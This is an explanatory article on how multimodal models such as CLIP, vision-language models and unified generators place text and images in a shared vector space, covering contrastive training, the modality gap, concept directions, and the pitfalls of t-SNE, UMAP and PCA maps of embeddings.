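# Visualising and editing the shared text-image spaces of multimodal models

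## How models put text and images in one space

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one modality, or kind of input or output. Here the modalities are text and images. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of pixel colours and a sentence as a string of characters, so the two can't be compared directly. Multimodal models convert both into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Training adjusts the model until the vectors for a photograph of a dog and for the words "a dog" are related in a useful way.

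Researchers study that relation by plotting the vectors, measuring the angles between them, splitting them into parts, turning them back into words or pictures, and changing them to see whether the model's output changes too. With each of these methods, it is hard to tell whether a connection is one the model uses or a by-product of the method.

### Vectors, layers and angles

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's vectors into new ones. A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word) at one layer. An embedding is the single vector that a model assigns to a whole image or text. A short sentence may have one embedding in one model and several hundred hidden states in another.

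The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line is the dot product (the numbers multiplied pairwise and added up), and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, with 0 for vectors at right angles. In a toy model whose embeddings have three numbers, a photograph of a dog gets (2, 1, 2), the caption "a dog" gets (1, 2, 2) and the caption "a bus" gets (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3. The photograph and "a dog" have a dot product of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. The photograph and "a bus" have a dot product of 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so their similarity is 0.44.

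Doubling a vector does not change its cosine similarities, but shifting all the vectors by the same amount does. Adding 10 to the first number of all three vectors gives the photograph a score of 0.995 with "a dog" and 0.97 with "a bus". Both scores are now close to 1, although the captions differ from each other exactly as before. A high cosine similarity therefore means little until we know what all the vectors have in common.

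### Three kinds of model

A dual encoder consists of one network for images and one for text, both of which end in embeddings of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training uses a contrastive loss, a number that the training procedure tries to make small. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, scale every embedding to length 1, and write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of text $j$. In the notation of *DiffCLIP* (2025), the loss is

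$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to image $i$'s own caption among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to a caption's own image among all the images. The loss falls as the model scores each true pair higher relative to the false pairs that share its image or caption. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each image with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

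The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a small difference in cosine similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose the right caption has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with an image and a single rival has 0.28. At $\tau=1$ the right caption gets 50.5% of the probability, and at $\tau=0.01$ it gets 88%. CLIP learns its temperature in training, starting from 0.07. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every CLIP model in its study had ended at exactly 0.01, the lowest value allowed. Differences of a few hundredths in cosine similarity, which look like noise on a plot, can therefore decide which caption gets most of the probability.

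The loss depends only on how similarities within a batch compare with one another. If they all fell by the same amount, the fractions would not change, so the loss does not directly require a photograph to lie close to its caption in absolute terms. In practice, image and text embeddings sit in separate regions, a separation that researchers call the modality gap. SigLIP (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*) replaces the comparison within the batch with a separate yes-or-no classification of every pairing, and adds a learned constant to each score. SigLIP still shows a gap, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes.

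A vision-language model here means a language model with an image encoder attached. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each. A small learned network, the projector, converts these into vectors $\mathbf{p}_i=\mathrm{proj}(\mathbf{v}_i)$ of the length the language model expects. The language model then receives the sequence $[\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_m,\mathbf{e}_1,\dots,\mathbf{e}_n]$, where each $\mathbf{e}$ represents a text token, and answers in text. The $\mathbf{p}_i$ are called visual tokens, and they pass through the same layers as the text tokens. In Gemma 3, for example, a SigLIP encoder turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patch vectors, averaging reduces these to 256, and a linear projection converts the 256 into visual tokens (*Dynamic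 Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

Models differ in how much of the model is trained on images, and this affects what a similarity between visual tokens and words can mean. Krojer and colleagues train only the projector in their main experiments, so any similarity comes from fitting images into a space learned from text alone. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen 2.5 VL's encoder is first trained with a CLIP-style objective, and then all three parts are trained together, so the text representations may also have moved towards the image representations.

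A unified multimodal model generates both text and images. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, study the strictest form, in which a picture is a run of discrete codes and one set of weights predicts the next item in a mixed sequence, whether word or image code:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

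The three models are UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. UniAR takes its image codes from an encoder already trained to align with language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use codes meant for reconstructing pixels. A separate decoder then turns the codes into a picture. UniAR's decoder is a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step (*Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification*, 2026).

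*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also uses "unified" for looser designs, in which a vision-language model passes its hidden states to a separate image generator, so text and images come from different weights. Most strictly unified models let a token draw only on the tokens before it, according to the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025), so the hidden states of an image that precedes a question cannot depend on the question.

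| Kind of model | Where a researcher can read vectors | What a researcher can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | Final embeddings; neurons and patch vectors inside either encoder | An embedding, before comparing it with captions or feeding it to an image generator; single neurons |
| Vision-language model | Patch vectors before the projector, visual tokens after it, hidden states at every layer | Any of these, with effects on the text answer |
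| Unified multimodal model | Hidden states of text tokens and image tokens at the same layers | Hidden states during generation, with effects on text or pictures |

### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to read or alter these vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its vector space. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so adding one fixed vector changes the gender of many words. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.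 Many cases support the weak version, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, so Lee, Canby and colleagues ask whether it should be called a hypothesis.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In one case from the survey, researchers trained probes (small classifiers that take hidden states as input) on a model of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while those for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the black-and-white probes might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

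Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) connected three meanings of "linear" in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It can mean that pairs of words that differ in one concept differ by vectors in a common subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept in the output. They showed that a suitable inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, unifies these meanings. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a language model's last layer.

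Yao, Li and Liu (2026) take the objection further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that a probe and a displacement are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If the first coordinate of the space is stretched tenfold, the first entry of a displacement grows tenfold, but the matching weight in a probe must shrink to a tenth of its size to give the same reading. A direction that works well as a probe therefore won't necessarily work well as a displacement.

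If a concept such as happiness has the same direction in text and images, the average difference between the hidden states of happy and sad sentences should point the same way as the average difference between those of happy and sad pictures. Adding the vector computed from sentences to the model's hidden states while it generates a picture should also make the picture happier. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

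Text and images can in principle share concept directions despite the modality gap. If every image vector were its caption's vector plus a fixed offset $g$, subtracting one image vector from another would cancel the offset, since $(a+g)-(b+g)=a-b$. Zeng and colleagues find both a clear gap and similar directions for many concepts in their unified models. It is harder to say how similar the directions must be to count as shared. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have cosine similarities that typically differ from zero by only about 0.016, so 0.2 may be far above chance. But real hidden states are spread unevenly, so the chance level has to be measured.

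### From the Halle Berry neuron to captions

In 2005 researchers reported neurons in the human brain that each respond to a particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's output. One responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character and to an image of the word "spider". The team judged 76% of 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable.

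All of this happens within CLIP's image encoder, where the "text" consists of pictures of words. The team found that a picture of a face and a picture of a name can activate the same neuron. They set aside the match with the text encoder as an expected result of the training objective.

As a result, writing words on an image can change how CLIP classifies it. When "pizza" was written eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's score for "pizza" was 83.7%, and its score for "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. Over 1,000 test images, writing "trash" on the picture changed the top answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and writing "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Goh and colleagues had chosen both strings by looking at what the relevant neurons respond to. The results are good evidence that written words affect classification, but weaker evidence about any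 particular neuron, because a word on the image changes many activations at once. The classifier also had no option for "a chihuahua with writing on it". In a more direct test, part of their work on emotions, they gave the encoder a blank image, raised one neuron's activation by hand, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up.

The same work contains an early example of the shift problem in cosine similarity. Images of the words "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both were printed in black on white. The team removed this artefact by subtracting the average over 10,000 words, but a real bias remained. The closest match to "Terrorist" that did not contain "terror" was "Muslims", at 0.52.

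Single neurons were also too small a unit for some concepts. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the OpenAI team reported finding no San Francisco neuron and suggested that the information might lie along a direction instead.

CLIP trained on images and text together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) instead studied an image encoder that had never trained on text, joined by one linear layer to GPT-J, a language model that had never trained on images. The combined model could caption photographs, so it had to translate between images and text somewhere. The team first matched each visual token in the linear layer's output to the nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary. Those words fitted the image no better than words near random vectors did.

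For each caption, they then ranked GPT-J's neurons by estimating how much each one's activity on the image patches contributed to the first noun. Most of the top neurons lay in layers 5 to 10 of 28, and their outputs often favoured related words. For example, one that detects horses promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Switching off up to 6,400 of the top-ranked neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average, and the corresponding concepts dropped out of captions. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. Some drop was expected, because the top neurons had been chosen for their estimated effect on that noun. The evidence is stronger because, when compared with outlines of objects in the images, these neurons were also active on the right regions more than random neurons were.

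The negative result about the linear layer now looks weaker. Schwettmann's team had compared visual tokens with isolated vocabulary entries, while Krojer and colleagues compared them with the hidden states of words in whole sentences. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, they could interpret 68% of visual tokens, against 32% with the vocabulary comparison. They tested different models, so the 2023 measurement stands, but the conclusion that the tokens were "not readable as words" now seems to reflect the comparison method rather than the tokens.

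### Present, arranged alike, used

Three claims run together easily in this literature. Suppose the concept is "happy".

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure can recover, for example, whether a scene is happy from the vectors for its image. A successful probe shows this. Information can be easier or harder to recover, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model represents a feature linearly and whether a linear readout can retrieve it. Either way, the model itself may not use the information. *A failure of Imagination* reports such a case in its full title, which states that vision-language models "fail to use visual representations for text".

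A different claim is that the information is arranged similarly in both modalities, so that happy and sad pictures differ in the same direction as happy and sad sentences, or have the same neighbours. Both modalities can contain the information without arranging it similarly, if each encodes it in its own way. Even a similar arrangement may not affect behaviour, because later layers may still treat the two sets of vectors differently.

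A model uses information if its output depends on that information. Only changing the vectors and observing the output can establish this dependence. A model can use the same information for text and images without arranging it the same way for both. Zeng and colleagues cite work in which researchers edited a fact on the text side of a model and found that the change mostly failed to appear in generated images, which suggests that the model did not draw on one store for both.

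The procedures in the following sections differ in which of these claims they can support. Two-dimensional maps and comparisons of neighbours give evidence about how the space is arranged. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and other methods label hidden states with words. Both show what a representation contains, and sometimes whether text and images share it. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without intervention. Removing a representation, or replacing it with one from another run, tests whether the model relies on it.

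## Drawing a two-dimensional map of the space

Studies of a shared space usually begin by plotting each embedding, a list of 512 or more numbers, as a dot in two dimensions. Image dots may gather on one side and text dots on the other, or photographs of dogs may appear near photographs of wolves, which suggests how the model organises its inputs. However, two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances among thousands of points in 512 dimensions, so every mapping method keeps some relations and loses others.

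### Preparing the embeddings

A workable sample for a map of CLIP's space is 2,000 photographs from about ten known classes, with one caption per photograph. Using five captions per photograph would add tight clumps of near-identical sentences that look like structure but don't show how text relates to images.

The next step is to scale every embedding to length 1. For such vectors $\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$, so ranking a point's neighbours by straight-line distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order.

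It helps to colour the finished map twice, once by modality and once by class. Lines from each image to its caption are also useful, and *Mind the Gap* (2022) drew them on UMAP plots of CLIP. They show whether captions lie beside their own images or beside other images, which is hard to tell from two overlapping clouds of dots alone.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP optimise

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the overall mean, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then finds the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance. Each point's coordinates along these two directions give its position on the map. Because this is a projection, a distance on the map never exceeds the true distance. Points that look far apart are therefore far apart in the full space, but points that look close may differ along a direction that PCA dropped. The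 share of the total variance that the two directions capture should always appear beside the plot.

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on distances and tries to keep neighbours together. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the full space, t-SNE turns these distances into probabilities that $j$ is a neighbour of $i$:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

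The user sets a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm chooses a width $\sigma_i$ for each point to match it. It then combines the two directions into $P_{ij}=(P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ points. On the map, where the points have positions $y_i$, nearness follows a different curve:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

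Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is large when neighbours in the original space (high $P_{ij}$) end up far apart on the map (low $Q_{ij}$), but small when distant points end up close together. Since $\sigma_i$ is smaller in denser regions, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size on the map. The optimisation also stops at a local minimum, so runs from different starting positions can give different maps.

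UMAP first builds a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with a weight on each link. It then arranges dots on the page so that a similar graph of the dots matches the original, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. *Reviewer #2* (2025) compared UMAP with t-SNE step by step and found that they model neighbours in much the same way and differ mainly in how they lay out the dots. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) wrote in *EmbedOR* that they knew of theoretical guarantees for t-SNE only under very strict assumptions about the data, and of no significant ones for UMAP. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) analyses what the algorithm actually minimises, but still advises readers to confirm by experiment anything they notice on a UMAP plot.

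| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Variance kept by a flat projection | Match between neighbour probabilities | Match between weighted neighbour graphs |
| Nearest neighbours | Often lost | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Distances between points | Can shrink, never grow | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Sizes of clusters | Kept along the two plotted directions | Unreliable | Unreliable |
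| Gaps between clusters | Kept along the two plotted directions | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Many researchers ignore these limits in their published maps. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that people often use the two methods to judge distances between clusters, which neither method is designed to preserve. The reviewers found no stated reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and recommend PCA or similar methods for comparing distances and densities.

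### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

If data consist of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE provably shows them. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can also produce a map with well-separated clusters from data with almost none.

This follows from the formula for $P_{j|i}$. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. If points in the same cluster lie 1 apart and points in two different clusters lie 2 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 to each gives 97 and 100, or distances of 9.85 and 10. Points in different clusters were twice as far apart as points in the same cluster and are now only 1.5% further apart, but t-SNE's objective, and so its set of possible maps, is unchanged.

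Bergam and colleagues measure cluster strength with the silhouette score. Each point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to points in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to points in the nearest other cluster. In the example, the silhouette score falls from 0.5 to 0.015. They prove more generally that for any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and whose t-SNE maps are identical to the original's at every perplexity.

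They built such an impostor for a well-known 50-dimensional dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Every point's neighbours were ranked in the same order in both datasets. The two t-SNE maps were nearly indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters barely stood out in a table of its pairwise distances. So the map showed fairly well which cells lie closest to each other, but not how much closer they are.

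The extreme case is a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other. It has no clusters, yet t-SNE can produce any map it is capable of producing from data arbitrarily close to a regular simplex. Starting from 200 points with all distances equal to 1, the team changed the squared distances by about 1% at most and obtained very different maps. This matters for embeddings because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equal. Embeddings with real but faint structure may therefore produce a map just as crisp as those with strong structure.

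Adding a single point to the data can hide real clusters in a t-SNE map. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two clusters in 400 points drawn from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. With one more point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, random points at distance $r$ from their mean lie about $1.4r$ from each other, so the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point and takes up much of the neighbour probability. Adding an average embedding to a t-SNE plot as a landmark carries this risk, so it is safer to compute the map without the landmark first.

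The effect also appeared with text embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, where adding 220 such central points halved the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into them. Bergam and colleagues proved that a single point's distance from the rest of a t-SNE map cannot exceed roughly 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. These results count against Jeon and colleagues' advice to use t-SNE to find outliers, at least very distant ones.

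UMAP shares some of these faults. In the same team's tests, it drew the impostor cells much like the real ones, although the clusters moved around, and it was just as unstable near a simplex. One central point disrupted it less than t-SNE, but several changed the shapes of its clusters considerably. These findings come from experiments on a few datasets, not proofs. Running PCA first, as is common, breaks the exact cancellation in t-SNE, but datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps in the team's tests.

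The cancellation can also help t-SNE find clusters obscured by random noise, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores such a constant. However, the cancellation also makes it harder to judge how distinct the clusters are.

### Catching artefacts with precision and recall

When a map splits a class in two, the split may come from the data, from the choice of neighbours or from the final layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by examining the neighbour graph before t-SNE or UMAP lays it out in two dimensions.

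Precision here is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Strict recall is the share of same-label points that the point links to directly. Lenient recall counts as missing only the same-label points that the point can't reach through a chain of same-label links, so it equals 1 when such links connect the whole class.

With three well-separated groups of 50 points, t-SNE at perplexity 2 had a precision of 1.0 but very low recall, and the map broke each group into many fragments. Lenient recall reached 1.0 at perplexity 5, and all the scores were 1.0 at perplexity 68. Precision then fell to 0.92 at perplexity 80 and 0.37 at 149, where most of the link weight joined points from different groups.

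UMAP produced artefacts on a dataset of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, each with 40 numbers and one of eight class labels. With the default of 15 neighbours, it drew one small class in two pieces with another class between them. The small class had very high lenient recall, so a chain of links in the graph connected the whole class, and the split must have come from the layout. A second run with identical settings drew the class in one piece. A larger class also appeared in fragments, but its recall was close to 0 because the graph lacked the links, so rerunning UMAP would not have joined the fragments.

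No single t-SNE perplexity suits every class in the same data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues found that a perplexity of 606 gave the best balance of precision and recall, well above the usual default of 30. The fragmented class needed 1,331 to form a single cluster, and at still higher values other classes began to overlap.

Labels can also fail to match the groups in the data. In recordings of six human activities, the graph mixed classes 0, 1 and 2 with each other, and 3 with 4, so the data fell into about three groups. If photographs labelled "wolf" and "husky" overlap on a map, the model may treat them as similar, and tuning the plot until they separate would hide that.

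### Maps that mix images and text

The modality gap usually dominates maps that show images and text together. Udandarao (2022), in *Understanding and Fixing the Modality Gap in Vision-Language Models*, drew t-SNE maps for CLIP and two similar models, BLIP and TCL, and each time found images and text in separate regions. To check that t-SNE had not created this separation, he compared the distances among 50,000 image and 1,000 text embeddings from CLIP. Distances between an image and a text were generally larger than distances between two images or between two texts. The separation is therefore real, although the width of the gap on a t-SNE map means little.

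In a PCA plot, the first axis is almost entirely the difference between modalities, unless some topic dominates the sample. With equal numbers of images and texts, a gap vector $g$ adds $\|g\|^2/4$ to the variance along its own direction, so a gap of length 0.8 adds 0.16. The total variance of unit vectors is at most 1, so the other 511 directions of a 512-dimensional space have less than 0.002 each on average.

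In t-SNE and UMAP, the gap removes the links that would connect an image to its caption. If a photograph's 15 nearest neighbours are all photographs, UMAP's graph has no link from it to any text. The graph splits into two unconnected parts, and their position on the page depends on the starting layout and on repulsion between dots. Lines from images to captions then run across the map, and whether they cross or stay parallel is not a reliable sign of how well the model matches images with captions. The precision score offers a quick test. If it is close to 1 with "image" and "text" as the labels, the map can't show which caption belongs to which image.

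Centring each modality subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, which removes the difference in means. In a toy space, a dog photo lies at (5, 1), a bus photo at (5, −1), the word "dog" at (0, 0.8) and the word "bus" at (0, −0.8). The dog photo's nearest neighbour is the bus photo, at distance 2, while "dog" is about 5 away. After centring, the dog photo lies at (0, 1) and "dog" is only 0.2 away. Distances within each modality stay the same because all its embeddings move by the same amount.

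Centring makes the image and text clouds overlap whatever they contain. Photographs of dogs and a set of recipes would overlap too, so overlap alone is not evidence of shared meaning. Better evidence is that captions fall near their own images, and this test is fair only if the averages are computed on a different set of pairs from those on the map. Centring also doesn't correct differences in spread, so the texts may still form a tighter cloud than the images.

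Udandarao rescaled the text-text and image-text distances to have the same mean and standard deviation as the image-image distances, and t-SNE then mixed the modalities. He takes this as confirmation that the gap is real and not a quirk of t-SNE. His comparison of distances is the better evidence, since equalising the three sets of distances should bring the clouds together.

His other remedy uses only image-text distances. For ImageNet, he made a table with one row and one column per class, in which each cell holds the distance from one class's images to a class name. A t-SNE map of this table grouped dogs with dogs and birds with birds, and the groups were cleaner when he averaged over all the images in a class. The averaging relies on the class labels, which helps to explain the cleaner groups. The map can show which classes the model treats as related, but not how well each name fits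 its own images, because those distances lie on the table's diagonal and t-SNE sets every point's probability of neighbouring itself to zero.

*ModalChorus* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for mapping images and text together. It divides image-image, text-text and image-text distances by their respective averages, then trains a small network to place the dots so that distances on the page correlate with the scaled distances. Training also penalises the network when image-text distances come out in the wrong order. Ye, Xiao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly mapping 500 photographs with 80 category names and checking the 30 nearest neighbours of each point. Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original space, and a perfect score is 1.

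| Method | Trustworthiness between modalities | Trustworthiness within modalities |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.918 | 0.730 |
| t-SNE | 0.929 | 0.910 |
| ModalChorus | 0.959 | 0.876 |

Ye and colleagues' method preserves image-text neighbours best but loses a little accuracy within each modality. They add that the older methods are worse than their scores between modalities suggest, because a reader can hardly compare distances across a wide gap. But a map from a method that evens out the gap isn't evidence that the model has no gap.

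A map on which the modalities merge should be accompanied by measurements. *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval* (2026) shows t-SNE clusters by modality that disappear after a learned projection, and also reports the gap between modalities as a distance. For images, this distance fell from 29.09 in one of the original spaces to 0.086 after the projection. The drop supports what the map shows, but a raw distance also falls when all the vectors shrink, so the spread within each modality should be reported alongside it.

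### Filtering embeddings before plotting

Sometimes the raw map is accurate but unhelpful. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for image search in which the user gives a reference picture and a text such as "in autumn colours". The pictures came from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ordinary objects. UMAP grouped CLIP's embeddings of them by artistic style, but users wanted to see them grouped by kind of object.

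The team therefore put three filters before UMAP. The first uses PCA to keep dimensions that help to tell meanings apart. The second pulls each embedding towards the prototype of its class. The third uses independent component analysis, which splits the data into statistically independent signals, to separate meaning from style. The classes are much clearer on the filtered map.

Part of that clarity comes from the filters, because pulling images towards their class prototypes creates clusters even where none exist. A simple version replaces each embedding $x$ with $0.1x+0.9c$, where $c$ is the average of its class. If the classes are random groups of 100 images, distances within and between groups are the same on average before the pull. Afterwards, typical distances between groups are about 1.4 times those within them, and t-SNE or UMAP will readily draw the groups as separate clusters.

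Dravilas and colleagues describe the pipeline as a heuristic and warn that distances and directions on the map have no exact meaning. The search ranks images by their cosine similarity to the query in CLIP's space, so two pictures that are close on the map can be far apart in the ranking. In a trial with eight students, the full tool raised the success rate from 37.5% to 87.5%, but most participants found the suggested rewordings of their text most helpful. One said the map "explains the structure, but I cannot use it quickly". The trial supports the tool as a whole but gives little evidence about the map.

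### Checks that support a map

The first check on any apparent pattern in a map is to look for it in the full space. If a photograph of a violin sits beside the caption "a string quartet" on the map, the researcher can list the photograph's nearest captions by cosine similarity and see whether that caption is near the top. A single figure for the whole map is the share of each point's 15 or 30 nearest neighbours in the full space that are also its nearest neighbours on the map, averaged over all points. If the embeddings have been centred or filtered, the researcher should list the nearest captions using both the original and the altered embeddings, because the results may differ.

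The next check is to rerun the layout with several random seeds and several perplexities or neighbour counts. A cluster that splits in one run but not in another, like the nerve fibres, is probably an artefact of the layout. Stable clusters can still mislead, because an impostor dataset would give the same exaggerated clusters in every run. Some specialists recommend starting t-SNE or UMAP from a PCA layout, which can improve the overall arrangement but also makes runs that share the starting layout agree more than they otherwise would.

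*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) presents a way to check individual dots in t-SNE and related maps, where a tiny change to an input can make its dot jump. Some of these jumps distort the overall layout and make it look more certain than it is, while others create small false clusters in arbitrary places. The method scores every dot for both problems and needs no labels. PCA has no such jumps, so it is useful to show a PCA plot of the same embeddings beside the nonlinear one. A separation that appears in both plots involves real distance. One that appears only in t-SNE or UMAP may still be real, but along directions that PCA dropped, so it must be checked against distances in the full space.

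The last check is to shuffle the labels. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), scientists often use such plots to confirm what they already expect, which invites bias. Recolouring the dots at random shows how much grouping people see by chance. If a filter used the labels, the whole pipeline has to run again on shuffled labels. For a map that shows images and captions together, the equivalent test is to give each image another image's caption and measure the distances between partners again. This leaves the overlap between the two clouds unchanged, so only a rise in those distances shows that the original captions were closer to their own images than to others.

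## Measuring and removing the separation between images and text

If a map of CLIP's space shows images on one side and text on the other, the next step is to measure that separation in the full space. A toy model with three-number embeddings shows what it can and cannot affect:

| Subject | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Bus | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

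All four vectors have length 1. The dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with its own caption (0.64 − 0.36), −0.36 with the bus caption and 0.36 with the bus photograph. Searching only the captions with either photograph will find the right caption, but searching captions and photographs together will return the other photograph first, although it shows something else.

### The gap vector, the pairwise gap and separability

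The gap vector is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding:

$$g=\mu_{\text{img}}-\mu_{\text{txt}}$$

In the toy model, $g$ is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) − (0.4, 0.4, −0.6) = (0, 0, 1.2). The usual measure of the gap's size is the length of $g$, which is 1.2 here. *Mind the Gap* reports a gap of 0.82 for CLIP on photographs and captions from COCO, a standard dataset. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports 0.49 to 0.57 for SLIP, a model that is also trained to match altered copies of the same image.

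These lengths are hard to compare between models, because one model may spread its embeddings more widely than another. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, therefore proposed a relative measure. It divides the average distance between an image and its own caption by the sum of that distance and a typical distance within each modality. The result is 0 if every image coincides with its caption.

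The pairwise gap is the difference $x_i-y_i$ between the embedding of one image and that of its caption. The pairwise gaps average to $g$, and in the toy model each of them equals $g$. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, treat this as roughly true of real models, because the distance between partners in their CLIP-style model of COCO averaged 1.153 with a variance of only 0.004. But pairwise gaps of similar length can still differ in direction. Their mean squared length is $\|g\|^2$ plus their variance around $g$. In this model the mean squared length is about 1.33, and $\|g\|$ is 0.47, so $\|g\|^2$ contributes only 0.22. The remaining five-sixths or so comes from differences between pairs, which no constant shift could remove.

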